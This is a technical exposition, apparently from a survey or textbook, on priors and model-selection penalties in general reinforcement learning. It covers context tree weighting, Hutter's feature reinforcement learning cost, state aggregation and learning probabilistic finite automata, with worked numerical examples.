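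With $D = 3$, for example, the complete trees of depth 2 and depth 3 both have a weight of 1/128, although the first has four contexts and the second has eight. Raising $D$ removes the discount for leaves at the old limit, because each now needs a toss to stop, which adds one bit per leaf to the penalty. Raising $D$ from 3 to 4 cuts the weight of the complete tree of depth 3 from 1/128 to 1/32,768, although its predictions are the same. Choosing a generous depth to be safe therefore lowers the prior weight of trees that reached the old limit.

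### Contexts that never occur

A tree's penalty counts all its nodes, but the parts of a tree that the history never reaches don't reduce the probability the mixture assigns to the data. Veness and colleagues define the KT block probability of an empty string as 1, so the weighted probability at a node with no data is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. Every possible shape of the tree below that node gives the same probability to the data, and the weights of these shapes sum to one.

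This can make the penalty for a rule far smaller than the penalty of any single tree that expresses it. For example, if a sequence repeats every 10 bits, the last 10 bits show where in the cycle it is, so a complete tree of depth 10 can predict it, at a penalty of 2,047 bits. But the sequence contains at most 10 different contexts of any given length, so it visits at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes at depths 0 to 3 and at most 10 at each depth from 4 to 9, for a total of at most 75. Every tree that splits at those nodes makes the same predictions on this sequence, however it treats other nodes. Together these trees have a prior weight of at least $2^{-75}$, which corresponds to a penalty of at most 75 bits.

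The prior therefore favours regular environments more than the tree penalty suggests. In a noisy environment, or when the agent takes many random actions, the history visits more contexts and this advantage disappears. A deep leaf also has no counts when the history first reaches it, so it predicts a 1 with probability 1/2, whereas shallower trees can still use the counts they have.

### Dependence on the coding of percepts

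CTW works with bits, so how recent an event is in its history depends on how the designer encodes percepts. Suppose an observation takes 8 bits, all 256 values occur, and the next bit depends on only one of those 8 bits. If the designer writes that bit last, it is the latest bit in the history, and the tree needs one split and a penalty of 3 bits. If the designer writes it first, the tree also has to split on the seven bits after it, which raises the penalty for the same environment to 511 bits. The penalty also rises if the next bit depends on which of two groups the value belongs to and no single bit separates the groups.

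The order of the fields within a percept matters too. In the Tiger problem, with the observation written before the reward, 7 reward bits and 2 action bits separate the previous observation from the next percept, so the observation's nearest bit is 10 places back. Writing the reward first would move that bit to 3 places back and raise the weight of the trees that use it on a given history from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-3}$. In practice the difference is smaller, because only three rewards occur and most patterns of the 7 bits never appear.

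The prior still depends on the order in which the designer wrote the bits when each percept bit has its own tree, because each tree reads the history backwards in that order. Veness and colleagues also considered treating each whole percept as a single symbol, with one branch for every possible percept. This removes the dependence on bit order, but the model can no longer use one part of an observation and ignore the rest.

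A context tree many bits deep may cover only a few characters of text. Franca and Tong use CTW to compare human writing with the output of language models. They train one CTW model on each kind of text, freeze both, and measure how many extra bits each model needs to encode text of the other kind. Their trees are 20 bits deep, and each character in plain English text takes 8 bits, so a prediction can use at most two and a half earlier characters. When the model predicts the last bit of a character, 7 of the 20 bits come from that same character, which leaves 13 bits, or just over one and a half earlier characters. Franca and Tong therefore treat the result as a test of spelling and short phrases, which cannot detect whether a text is coherent. Even at this depth there are about a million possible contexts, and many never occur in the 512 documents they use for training.

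Each byte is written with its most significant bit first, so the bit just before the next character shows whether the previous character's code is odd or even. All five vowels have odd codes in ASCII, so this bit carries some useful information. The bit that shows whether the letter was a capital is six places back. The tree prior therefore gives much more weight to a tree that makes only the first distinction than to one that makes the second, because of a numbering scheme chosen for other reasons.

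### Adjusting the splitting probability

A designer who wants larger or smaller trees can replace the fair coin with the adjustable stopping probability $\beta$ of Kontoyiannis and colleagues. For an alphabet of $m$ symbols, where each split creates $m$ children, a tree with $|T|$ leaves, $L_D(T)$ of them at maximum depth, has the prior weight

$$\pi(T) = \alpha^{|T|-1}\beta^{|T|-L_D(T)}, \qquad \alpha = (1-\beta)^{1/(m-1)}$$

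For binary sequences, a moderate change in $\beta$ has a large effect on the trees because $\beta = 1/2$ is the boundary case. With $\beta = 0.7$, a node has 0.6 children on average, and the average tree has fewer than two leaves, however large $D$ is. With $\beta = 0.2$, a node has 1.6 children on average, and more than three quarters of trees reach the depth limit, whatever its value. These figures again follow from the branching process. Kontoyiannis and colleagues note that for $\beta$ below 1/2, a split just above the depth limit increases a tree's weight, so the prior penalizes larger trees consistently only if $\beta \ge 1/2$.

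For larger alphabets, *Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) uses the default $\beta = 1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$, which is 1/2 for binary sequences, 3/4 for three symbols and 7/8 for four. For 256 symbols, the splitting probability $1-\beta$ is $2^{-255}$. CTW gives the same joint probability to the 255 binary splits needed to separate 256 values, since each has probability 1/2. However, the binary version can stop partway and split only on the bits that matter.

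A single value of $\beta$ controls how large trees tend to be, but cannot favour one part of the history over another. A more flexible prior gives each node $s$ its own splitting probability $g_s$, with $1 - g_s$ corresponding to $\beta$. Saito, Nakahara and Matsushima (2026) use this prior in *Soft Bayesian Context Tree Models for Real-Valued Time Series* and trace it to a 2007 paper by Matsushima and Hirasawa. An agent's designer could set the values of $g_s$ to make splits on observation bits more likely than splits on reward bits, which would undo some of the encoding's effects.

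### Weights on individual contexts

It is hard to see what a set of splitting probabilities implies for the whole tree. For example, the variant of CTW that gives every tree the same weight strongly favors large trees because there are more of them, even though equal weights sound neutral.

Paulichen and Freguglia propose that the user assign a weight to each possible context instead. A tree's score is the product of the weights of its leaves, and dividing by the sum of all scores turns these into a prior. CTW is the case with weight 1/4 for leaves above the maximum depth and 1/2 for leaves at it. A three-leaf tree with no leaf at maximum depth scores $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$. The scores of all trees sum to 1/2, so its prior weight is 1/32, as the tree code requires. Other weights express other beliefs:

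| Prior | Weight of a context of length $\ell$ | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $c$ | Few contexts if $c < 1$, many if $c > 1$ |
| Depth window | 1 inside a chosen range of lengths, 0 outside | All trees whose contexts lie in the range, equally |
| Target depth $l$ | $\beta^{-\lvert \ell - l\rvert}$ with $\beta > 1$ | Contexts close to length $l$, as in a repeating cycle |
| Renewal | 0 if a chosen symbol appears before the end of the context, 1 otherwise | Memory that never reaches back past the latest occurrence of that symbol |

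Here, a context's end means its oldest symbol. A renewal prior suits a source that starts afresh after some event, such as the end of a sentence. It would also suit an environment that resets after a recognizable percept. In the R package *bacontrees*, Freguglia and Paulichen (2026) let users supply any weight function of this kind.

Node weights are more convenient than splitting probabilities, but they express the same priors. Paulichen and Freguglia show that any set of weights corresponds to a set of splitting probabilities, one for each node, and vice versa. CTW's fast recursion therefore works with all these priors, and none of them can favor a tree for having similar subtrees.

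Paulichen and Freguglia also tested how much the choice of prior matters. They generated binary sequences from a known tree with seven contexts and depth 3, and set the maximum depth to 10. With 200 bits of data, the true tree was the most probable under only two of the eleven priors they compared, both of which had a target depth of 3. With 2,500 bits, it was the most probable under all eleven.

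The differences in prediction were small. The best target-depth prior would have compressed the 200-bit sequence by about 4 bits more than CTW, and the 2,500-bit sequence by about 9 bits more. CTW gives the true tree a weight of $2^{-13}$, so knowing the tree in advance could have saved at most 13 bits.

A harsh penalty helped identify the true tree but made prediction worse. With a constant weight of $e^{-5}$ for each context, the true tree had 99.4% of the posterior weight after 2,500 bits, compared with 68% under CTW. But encoding the same sequence took about 31 bits more than with CTW, because larger trees took much longer to gain enough weight to affect the predictions.

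## How does feature reinforcement learning penalise the number of states?

Feature reinforcement learning penalises a model for every transition probability it has to learn, and the number of these probabilities grows roughly with the square of the number of states. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) proposed the approach, and *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) developed it in more detail. The approach looks for one good way of sorting histories into states, whereas context tree weighting averages over many models. It scores each candidate by the number of bits needed to encode the resulting states and rewards. Its penalty on a model keeps rising as the history gets longer, while the tree prior's penalty is fixed before any data arrive.

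### From histories to states

A feature map $\Phi$ assigns every history $h_t$ to a state $s_t = \Phi(h_t)$ in a finite set. Hutter wants to automatically find a map whose states form a small Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Good methods exist for learning and solving small MDPs, but they rely on counting how often each state leads to another, which is impossible with raw histories because no history occurs twice.

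Many problems have a natural map of this kind. In chess against an opponent who never changes strategy, the current position is enough. In classical physics, the positions of objects at the two latest moments determine what happens next. The map that keeps the entire history also loses no information, but its states never repeat, so the agent cannot learn from them.

A feature reinforcement learning agent does not need to predict its observations. For example, a robot with a camera cannot predict every pixel of the next image, and does not need to. MC-AIXI-CTW, by contrast, has to assign a probability to every bit of every percept, including bits that are irrelevant to reward.

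### A code for unknown frequencies

The score starts from a code for a simple sequence. Suppose that $n$ symbols come independently from the same distribution over $m$ values, and that value $i$ occurs $n_i$ times. If both sender and receiver knew the observed frequencies $n_i/n$, the sequence would take $nH$ bits, where $H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\log_2\frac{n_i}{n}$ is the entropy of those frequencies. The receiver doesn't know them, so the code has to include them as well. A sample of $n$ symbols determines a frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and stating a number to that accuracy takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits. The last frequency follows from the others, which gives

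$$CL(\mathbf{n}) = nH + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

For 100 symbols with counts of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the first term is 184.6 bits and the second is 10.0 bits. Hutter shows that several other methods give the same length up to a constant, including one that predicts each symbol from the counts of the symbols before it, as the KT estimator does.

### Coding the states and the rewards

In an MDP, the states that follow a given state $s$ and action $a$ are independent draws from one distribution. Hutter therefore splits the state sequence into separate lists, one for each pair $(s,a)$, and applies the code above to each list. The rewards get the same treatment, with one list for each combination of state, action and next state. The total cost of a map is

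$$\text{Cost}(\Phi \mid h_n) = CL(s_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + CL(r_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + CL(\Phi)$$

The last term is the length of a description of the map. Hutter includes it to choose between maps that agree on the history so far but would treat longer histories differently. He allows the designer to drop it when all the candidate maps are simple.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $SA$ lists of next states, and each needs $S-1$ frequencies. If the agent visits all pairs equally often, the frequencies alone cost

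$$\frac{SA(S-1)}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{SA}$$

With 10 states and 2 actions, this is about 508 bits after 1,000 steps and 1,405 bits after a million. With 20 states, it is about 5,550 bits after a million, nearly four times as much. The reward lists add a second term that also grows with the square of $S$, because there can be one list for each pair of states and each action.

CTW also has a learning penalty for each leaf, which grows as about half the logarithm of the number of visits. But each leaf has only one probability to estimate, for a single bit, while each state in an MDP needs a distribution over $S$ possible next states. The total penalty therefore grows linearly with the number of contexts in a suffix tree, but quadratically with the number of states in a feature map.

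### The sparse code

In most environments, a state leads to only a few others, and the formula above still charges for every transition that never occurs. Hutter's sparse code spends one bit on each possible next state to mark whether it ever occurs, and then states frequencies only for those that do. If $m'$ of the $m$ values occur, the length is

$$CL'(\mathbf{n}) = nH + \frac{m'-1}{2}\log_2 n + m$$

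For a list of 1,000 next states in which only two of 100 possible states occur, the plain code uses 493 bits for frequencies and the sparse code uses 105. With the sparse code, the part of the penalty that grows with time depends on the number of distinct transitions that occur, but the markers still add $S^2A$ bits in total.

Hutter's 2008 version also leaves out the marker bits, so a transition that never occurs adds no bits. The choice between these codes can matter more than the number of states. For example, a map that keeps the last ten binary observations has 1,024 states with two successors each. With one action, after a million steps, the frequencies in the state code take about 5.2 million bits under the plain code, about 1.05 million under the sparse code, and about 5,100 under the 2008 formula. With a maximum depth of 10, CTW's tree prior adds 1,023 bits for the shape of the complete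 tree.

### A tiny example

Hutter illustrates the cost function with an environment that has one action. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is $r_t = 2o_{t-1} + o_t$, so the last two flips determine which of four rewards the agent receives. Each candidate map reduces the history to its last $k$ observations, and Hutter sets $CL(\Phi)$ to zero. He also simplifies the reward code so that a reward depends only on the state the agent has just reached.

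With $k = 0$ there is only one state, so encoding the states takes no bits. The four rewards look equally likely, so each takes 2 bits, and their three free frequencies add $\tfrac32\log_2 n$ bits. With $k = 1$, each new state is one of two equally likely states and takes 1 bit. The new state narrows the reward to two possibilities, so the reward takes another bit. With $k = 2$, the new state again takes 1 bit, but it determines the reward, so the rewards take no bits beyond those for their frequencies. This map has four states, each with three free frequencies for the next state and three for the reward, which makes 24 in all.

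| Observations remembered | Cost in bits | After 25 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2n + \tfrac32\log_2 n$ | 57.0 | 210 | 2,015 |
| 1 | $2n + 4\log_2(n/2)$ | 64.6 | 223 | 2,036 |
| 2 | $n + 12\log_2(n/4)$ | 56.7 | 156 | 1,096 |
| 3 | $n + 40\log_2(n/8)$ | 90.8 | 246 | 1,279 |

The correct map, with two observations, overtakes the blind one at step 25. The formulas also put it ahead below about ten steps, but this is an artefact, because they omit constant terms and at $n = 4$ assign no penalty to the 24 frequencies.

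The map with one observation never has the lowest cost. It shortens the reward code by one bit per step but lengthens the state code by the same amount, so encoding its extra frequencies only raises the total. Hutter expects approximate maps to do better in more realistic problems. The map with three observations predicts as well as the correct one, but its larger penalty keeps its cost above the blind map's until step 163. The sparse code brings that forward to step 96, but hardly changes when the correct map's cost falls below the blind map's, which moves from step 25 to 26.

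### What the code describes

Under the minimum description length principle, a statistician chooses the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Hutter's cost has a similar form, but he states that it isn't a description length in this sense. The code leaves out the observations, which make up most of the data, and includes the states, which the map creates. Two maps turn the same history into different state sequences, so comparing their costs means comparing codes for different strings. A receiver could also decode the states and rewards without knowing $\Phi$, which makes the term $CL(\Phi)$ redundant as part of a code.

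Hutter argues in its defence that rewards are what matter to the agent, but it cannot model them without states. He therefore prefers to read the whole expression as a code for the rewards that has to include the states. If the expression coded only the states, a single state would always score best, because its state sequence takes no bits. The state code is needed to stop the map from splitting histories ever more finely to make the rewards look predictable.

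Another reason to keep the state code in the cost is that the reward code for step $t$ may use the state $s_t$, which the map computes from a history that already contains the reward $r_t$. A map that copied the latest reward into the state would therefore reduce the entropy part of the reward code to zero without predicting anything. Its state code would still be long, because the next state would be as hard to predict as the next reward. In the tiny example, too, all the uncertainty about the future is in the state code.

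Hutter suspects that the cost penalises large state spaces too heavily, and he proposes an alternative called ICost, which sums the probability of the observed rewards over every state sequence that could have produced them. The states therefore no longer need a separate code, but the penalty for frequencies still grows with the square of the number of states. He leaves open whether ICost is the right criterion.

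### A case where the blind map wins

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) gives an example in which the state code outweighs everything else. The environment has two observations and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. When the observation changes, the reward is 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent's actions have no effect.

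Yang-Zhao and colleagues compare a map that records whether the observation has just changed with a blind map that has a single state. The informative map needs 0.47 bits per step to encode its states and 0.047 to encode the rewards, for a total of 0.517. The blind map needs no bits for states and only 0.08 for rewards, because a reward of 1 occurs just once in a hundred steps. The blind map therefore has the lower total, and the gap grows with more data. Yang-Zhao and colleagues add that sparse rewards make the problem worse, since failing to predict a rare reward increases the total by very few bits.

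The example is less damaging than it looks, because the change and the reward arrive in the same percept. Changes are independent of everything before them, so the chance of a reward in the next percept is always 1%. The informative map explains rewards as they arrive but does not help to forecast them, so the blind map is the right choice for forecasting.

The objection returns if each reward arrives one step after the change that allows it. The costs stay the same, but the informative map now helps predict rewards in advance, since the chance of a reward is 10% after a change and zero otherwise. The blind map still has the lower original cost. It also has the lower ICost, because once ICost sums over the possible states, the rewards look like independent events with probability 1% under either map, and the blind map has fewer frequencies to encode.

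Yang-Zhao and colleagues respond by dropping the state code and keeping only the reward code and the description of the map. In both versions of the example, this selects the informative map over the blind one, but it also removes the protection against a map that copies the latest reward. Their agent builds its states from a supplied list of yes-or-no tests on the history, so whether such a map is available depends on the list. The agent then averages over suffix trees built on these tests, and the usual tree prior again penalises size, in a different form.

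A milder remedy is to give the state code less weight. *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) multiplies the state code by 0.1 and the reward code by 0.9. It also multiplies the penalty for the frequencies by 0.1, since with limited data this penalty can prevent a better map from being chosen for a long time. In the example above, the blind map still wins with these weights, because its score of 0.073 bits per step is lower than the informative map's 0.089. The weight on the state code would have to fall below about 0.067 for the informative map to win.

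### What happens with unlimited data

Hutter and Sunehag (2010) prove in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* that a cost of this general kind eventually selects a map that predicts as well as possible. Their main theorem concerns an agent that only predicts a sequence, and their cost is the code length of that sequence plus a penalty on the number of states.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many candidate maps, and that each works like a finite-state machine whose current state depends only on a bounded number of recent symbols. It also assumes that a machine of the same kind generates the sequence, and that each of its states can be reached from every other. The penalty must grow more slowly than $n$, as half a logarithm per frequency does. Under these conditions, with probability one, there is a time after which every map the cost selects leads to the best limiting model.

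A map with a worse limiting model loses a fixed number of bits per step on average, so its disadvantage grows in proportion to the number of steps $n$. The penalty grows more slowly, so this disadvantage eventually exceeds anything the map saves through a smaller penalty. The proof doesn't establish how large $n$ must be for this to happen, or that the selected map is the smallest one that predicts equally well.

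With infinitely many candidate maps, the penalty also has to grow fast enough, or ever larger maps could keep being selected because they fit chance patterns in the data. Hutter and Sunehag show that if it does, and if there are only finitely many maps of each size, minimising the cost function eventually selects a best-predicting map with no more states than the optimal model. They only conjecture that the standard half-logarithm penalty is strong enough.

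For an agent that acts, the corresponding theorem uses ICost and also requires the frequency of each action in each state of the true machine to converge. Its guarantee is weaker, because ICost models only the rewards, and Hutter and Sunehag caution that it may ignore observations that help only for a limited number of steps ahead. The delayed version of the example above is such a case, since each warning concerns only the next reward.

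The original cost is safer when the observations can be recovered from the states, for example when the map keeps at least the latest observation. The cost is then in effect a code for observations and rewards together, and the main theorem applies to that joint sequence. Neither map in the example of Yang-Zhao and colleagues meets this condition, and Hutter and Sunehag warn that with such maps, minimising the original cost can give too few states.

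The theorem requires every state to stay reachable, which excludes environments with irreversible mistakes. Hutter (2009) describes the real world as failing this requirement, so the theorem does not cover the setting for which he designed the cost.

### Choosing one map or averaging over many

Finding the map with the lowest cost requires a search method as well as a cost function. Hutter's 2009 paper suggests a random search over suffix trees that splits or merges states one step at a time. The search accepts any change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises it by $\Delta$ bits with probability $2^{-\Delta}$. Accepting some increases lets the search escape from a poor map whose immediate neighbours are all worse.

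Nguyen and colleagues ran ten such searches in parallel, some more likely than others to accept a worse tree, and swapped trees between them. They searched only trees in which the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. The tree with contexts 0, 001, 101 and 11 does not meet this condition. If the state is 0 and a 1 arrives, the new state could be 001 or 101, and the old state does not determine which. Splitting one leaf can therefore require splitting others, which adds more states.

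For suffix trees, there is also an exact method. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2021), in *Context Tree Maximizing* (a 2012 conference paper whose online edition carries the later date), replaced the random search with an algorithm closely related to CTW that returns a single tree. At each node above the maximum depth, Veness and colleagues add a term for stopping and a term for branching. Context tree maximising keeps the larger of the two:

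$$P_m^s = \max\left\{\tfrac12 P_{kt}(a_s,b_s),\; \tfrac12 P_m^{0s}P_m^{1s}\right\}$$

At the maximum depth, it uses the KT probability, as before. Following the larger terms down from the root gives the tree with the highest product of prior weight and probability of the data.

For the history 010101 with maximum depth 2, the earlier CTW example, the term for stopping at the root is 3/256 (6/512) and the term for branching is 9/512, so the method chooses a tree that branches. Four such trees tie, and each gives a probability of 0.83 that the next bit is 0, compared with 0.79 under CTW. The chosen tree has only 3/14 of the posterior weight, so an agent that uses it alone ignores most of the uncertainty about the model.

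This recursion needs a score with separate factors for separate branches. The tree prior provides one, but Hutter's state code does not, because splitting one state adds a possible successor to every other state's list. How much a split in one branch changes the code length therefore depends on the rest of the tree.

The leaves of a single tree can serve as the states of an MDP, so the agent can use Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects one estimate after every step. MC-AIXI-CTW uses a mixture of trees, which provides no small set of states for storing such estimates, so it has to simulate many possible futures before each action. Nguyen and colleagues report that the single-tree agent found policies as good as those of MC-AIXI-CTW on six test problems, in about a tenth of the time.

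### States that need not be Markov

Hutter's cost function assigns a lower cost to maps whose states behave like an MDP, but an agent can sometimes make good decisions without this property. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows that an agent can merge histories with different futures if every action has the same value after each of them. An action's value is the total future reward it leads to under the best later choices, with a reward $k$ steps later weighted by $\gamma^k$.

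For example, let $\gamma = 1/2$ and suppose that there is only one action. After history A, the agent receives a reward of 1 and then nothing. After history B, it receives 0 and then a reward of 1 at every later step, which is worth 2 from that point on. Both histories have a value of 1, since $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 2$. If a map merges them, the result is not Markov, because the next reward depends on which history occurred. An MDP that models the merged state as a mixture of A and B, in any proportions, still gives it the correct value of 1.

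Hutter's general argument works the same way. He builds an MDP by averaging the transition probabilities over the histories that the map sends to each state. The true values satisfy an equation that relates the value of an action to the next reward and the value of what follows. If all the histories in a state share the same values, averaging the equation over them leaves those values unchanged, so they also solve the corresponding equation for the MDP. That equation has only one solution, so solving the MDP gives the correct values and the best actions. If the values within a state differ slightly, the result holds approximately.

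*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends this to merging state-action pairs and gives an example where groups of histories have different dynamics but equal action values. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes the same example in a longer treatment.

The original ΦMDP cost can penalise such merging. If A and B share a state, the next reward becomes harder to predict and the reward code gets longer. With enough data, the added code length can outweigh the penalty for an extra state, and the cost then favours keeping A and B separate even though the distinction doesn't affect the agent's choices. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) avoid the intermediate MDP by extending Q-learning to states computed from histories, so that the search for a map can optimise value estimates directly.

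Hutter also derives a limit on the number of states that holds for every environment. An agent can group histories into states by rounding the optimal value of each action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, values lie between 0 and 10, so intervals of width 0.1 give 100 possibilities per action. Two actions then need at most 10,000 states, and five need at most ten billion. The loss in reward can exceed the width of an interval because errors accumulate over time. The agent also still has to find the map from histories to states, and it can't compute the rounding directly because it doesn't know the optimal values at the start.

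## What changes when the models are finite automata?

A finite automaton can retain a fact about the past indefinitely, whereas a suffix tree uses only recent history, up to its maximum depth. Suffix trees therefore cannot represent some environments that need only two states. But automata are much harder to learn. Context tree weighting (CTW) sums exactly over all trees, but its method does not carry over to automata, and even finding one smallest automaton that fits the data is intractable in the worst case. Learners either search for a good machine without a guarantee of finding it or consider only very small machines.

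### Automata with probabilities

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) has a finite set of states, including a start state. Each state gives a probability to every possible next symbol, and a table lists the next state for each current state and symbol. The symbols are random, but the start state and the symbols together determine the path through the states. In a general hidden Markov model, by contrast, Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013) point out in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* that many different paths, often exponentially many, can produce the same symbols. For an agent, the next state depends on the current state, the action and the percept, and each state has separate percept probabilities for each action.

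We can turn any suffix tree of depth $D$ into a PDFA by using the last $D$ bits as the state. This takes $2^D$ states, but often far fewer are enough. For example, in the tree with contexts 0, 001, 101 and 11, a 1 after context 0 could lead to either 001 or 101. Splitting 0 into 00 and 10 removes the ambiguity and gives a five-state automaton. In general, a state only has to record the longest suffix of the history that is a prefix of some leaf's context, so a tree with $L$ leaves needs at most $LD + 1$ states.

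The reverse conversion, from an automaton to a suffix tree of finite depth, works only if the automaton has bounded memory, meaning that a fixed number of recent symbols always determines its current state. Hutter and Sunehag, whose consistency theorem assumes bounded memory, show that such an automaton corresponds to a complete suffix tree whose depth is that number, with each state standing for a group of leaves.

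### A machine that counts to two

The parity machine is a small example with two states, "even" and "odd". In each cycle, the agent either waits or asks. If it waits, it observes a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the machine switches states if the flip is 1. If it asks, it observes 0 in the even state and 1 in the odd state, and the state does not change. The machine thus tracks whether the number of ones among the flips so far is even, and outputs this only when the agent asks.

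Suppose that a suffix tree looks back over the last $d$ cycles, and that the agent waited throughout them. Two histories that differ only in one earlier flip end at the same leaf of the tree, so the tree must make the same prediction for both. But if the agent now asks, the two histories lead with certainty to opposite answers. If the agent's questions come at times unrelated to the flips, the tree can do no better than a probability of 1/2, however much data it has. A deeper tree has the same problem when the agent waits longer.

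An agent that asks every third cycle would not be affected by this weakness. A recent answer would always be within the tree's depth, and the tree could have a leaf for every pattern of flips since that answer. How well a tree can substitute for an automaton therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the environment.

The Even Process, which Strelioff and Crutchfield use as a test case, is a milder example with no actions. In state A, it is equally likely to produce a 0 and stay in A or produce a 1 and move to state B. In state B, it always produces a 1 and returns to A. Ones therefore come in runs of even length. No tree of bounded depth represents this exactly, because the state can't be determined when the tree's whole context is ones. But every 0 reveals the state, so a tree of depth 20 with only 21 leaves fails to determine it on average once in 1,024 steps, whereas in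 the parity machine no number of coin flips reveals the state.

### Why small automata are hard to find

In *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data* (1978), E. Mark Gold studied the problem of finding an automaton with the fewest states that correctly classifies every string in a given list, where each string is marked as accepted or rejected. He proved that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

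Settling for a slightly larger automaton does not help. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot Be Approximated within Any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton of at most $S^k$ states when the smallest has $S$, for any fixed $k$. Both results concern worst-case data, and ordinary data may be easier. But *Constructing States for Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmud, 2010) notes that learning PDFAs is also NP-hard when different states can have the same distribution over the next symbol, and that such states are common in reinforcement learning. For instance, both states of the parity machine produce fair coin flips until the agent asks.

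Ten states with two symbols allow $10^{20}$ transition tables, far fewer than the roughly $10^{181}$ trees of depth up to 10 that CTW averages over, so the difficulty does not come from the number of models. CTW can average over so many trees because a context means the same thing in every tree. The node for histories ending in 10 receives the same bits in every tree that contains it, so one pair of counts serves them all. The shape of the tree below one branch also has no effect on the other branches, so the probability of the data splits into the separate factors that CTW's recursion needs.

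A state in an automaton has no such fixed meaning. The whole transition table determines which bits arrive in state 3, and redirecting a single transition can change the counts in every state from then on. Different machines therefore cannot share their counts, and the sum over machines does not split into independent parts.

### Growing a machine by trial and error

Mahmud accepts that the search may fail to find the best machine. His models are PDFAs extended with actions. Each state stores, for each action, a distribution over the next reward and another over the next state. Observations determine which state comes next, and the model predicts them only to that extent.

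To score a machine, he traces the history through it and counts how often each reward $r$ followed each pair of state $s$ and action $a$. If $\theta_{s,a}(r)$ is the probability of that reward and $m_{s,a}(r)$ is the count, the likelihood of the rewards is

$$\prod_{s,a}\prod_r \theta_{s,a}(r)^{m_{s,a}(r)}$$

The score averages this over the unknown probabilities under a Dirichlet prior, which extends the KT prior's family to more than two outcomes. Unlike Hutter's cost function for feature maps, this score includes no code for the states. It also uses the state from before the reward arrives, so copying the latest reward into the state cannot improve a machine's score. In the example of Yang-Zhao and colleagues where each reward arrives one step after its warning, the map that records the warning would score better.

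The drawback is that the score reflects a difference between two states only if that difference eventually affects rewards. Mahmud explicitly assumes that it does. If the answers in the parity machine don't affect reward, a single state predicts every reward just as well.

Mahmud gives the same prior probability to every machine with fewer states than some very large limit. Since there are far more large machines than small ones, almost all of the prior probability lies on machines near that limit. The method can still select a small machine, because averaging over unknown reward probabilities penalises each additional state, much as CTW's mixture penalises each additional leaf. The search also starts with a single state and adds new ones one at a time.

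The search considers only machines shaped like a tree with loops, where each arrow leads to a child or back to an ancestor. Every machine has an equivalent of this form, though it may need exponentially more states. At each step, the search proposes either a new leaf (with probability 0.6) or a loop back to an ancestor (with probability 0.4), and nearer ancestors are more likely targets. It accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one, divided by 25 and capped at one. A change that leaves the score unchanged thus has a 4% chance of acceptance, which slows the growth of useless states.

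Mahmud compared this method with Utile Suffix Memory, an earlier agent that grows a suffix tree and uses its leaves as states. On three noisy mazes, the two agents eventually needed about the same number of steps to reach the goal. The automata had 45, 68 and 91 states on average, against 205, 232 and 624 for the suffix trees. But despite having fewer states, Mahmud's agent took many more steps in the early trials, and its search took about five minutes instead of tens of seconds.

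Automata showed their advantage in harvesting tasks. An agent tends four, five or seven crops, each with two phases of growth. Each action advances the chosen crop with probability 0.7 and otherwise advances another one. The agent sees which crop has just grown and must harvest a ripe crop immediately, before it spoils. To know a crop's phase, the agent has to count its growth steps, however long ago they happened, so no fixed stretch of recent history is enough. Mahmud's agent collected far more reward than the suffix-tree agent on all three versions. The suffix-tree agent kept adding states and had about 400 more than Mahmud's on average.

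### Listing every small machine

Strelioff and Crutchfield avoid the search by testing every machine in a complete library. It contains all 36,660 binary machines with one to five states that meet a condition explained below. Their prior is an explicit state-count prior. A machine $M$ with $|M|$ states has the weight

$$P(M) \propto e^{-\beta |M|}$$

They recommend $\beta = 4$ for this library, which divides a machine's weight by about 55 for each additional state, a penalty of 5.8 bits. The choice matters because large machines are so numerous. The shares in this table follow from their formula and their counts:

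| States | Machines | Share of prior, β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003% | 5.4% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.02% | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 78 | 0.2% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1,388 | 3.8% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 35,186 | 96.0% | 63.4% | 0.3% |

With $\beta = 2$, each five-state machine has about 1/3,000 of the weight of the one-state machine, yet together the five-state machines hold most of the prior. Strelioff and Crutchfield found that on short sequences this setting produced estimates with too much structure, while $\beta = 4$ approached the right amount from below. The choice made little difference on long sequences.

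The number of automata also grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so no value of $\beta$ gives a valid prior over automata of every size. A user has to cap the number of states or choose a penalty that grows faster. CTW's tree prior avoids this problem because its penalty per leaf is large enough to offset the growth in the number of trees.

To score a machine, Strelioff and Crutchfield try each start state and follow the data through the transitions. If they reach a state with no transition for the next symbol, they rule out that start state. Otherwise, they count how often each transition is used and average the probability of the data over the unknown transition probabilities, with a uniform prior. A state with two exits, used $a$ and $b$ times, contributes the factor $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$, and a state with one exit contributes 1. Averaging over start states gives the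 probability of the data under the machine, and Bayes' rule then gives the machine's posterior weight.

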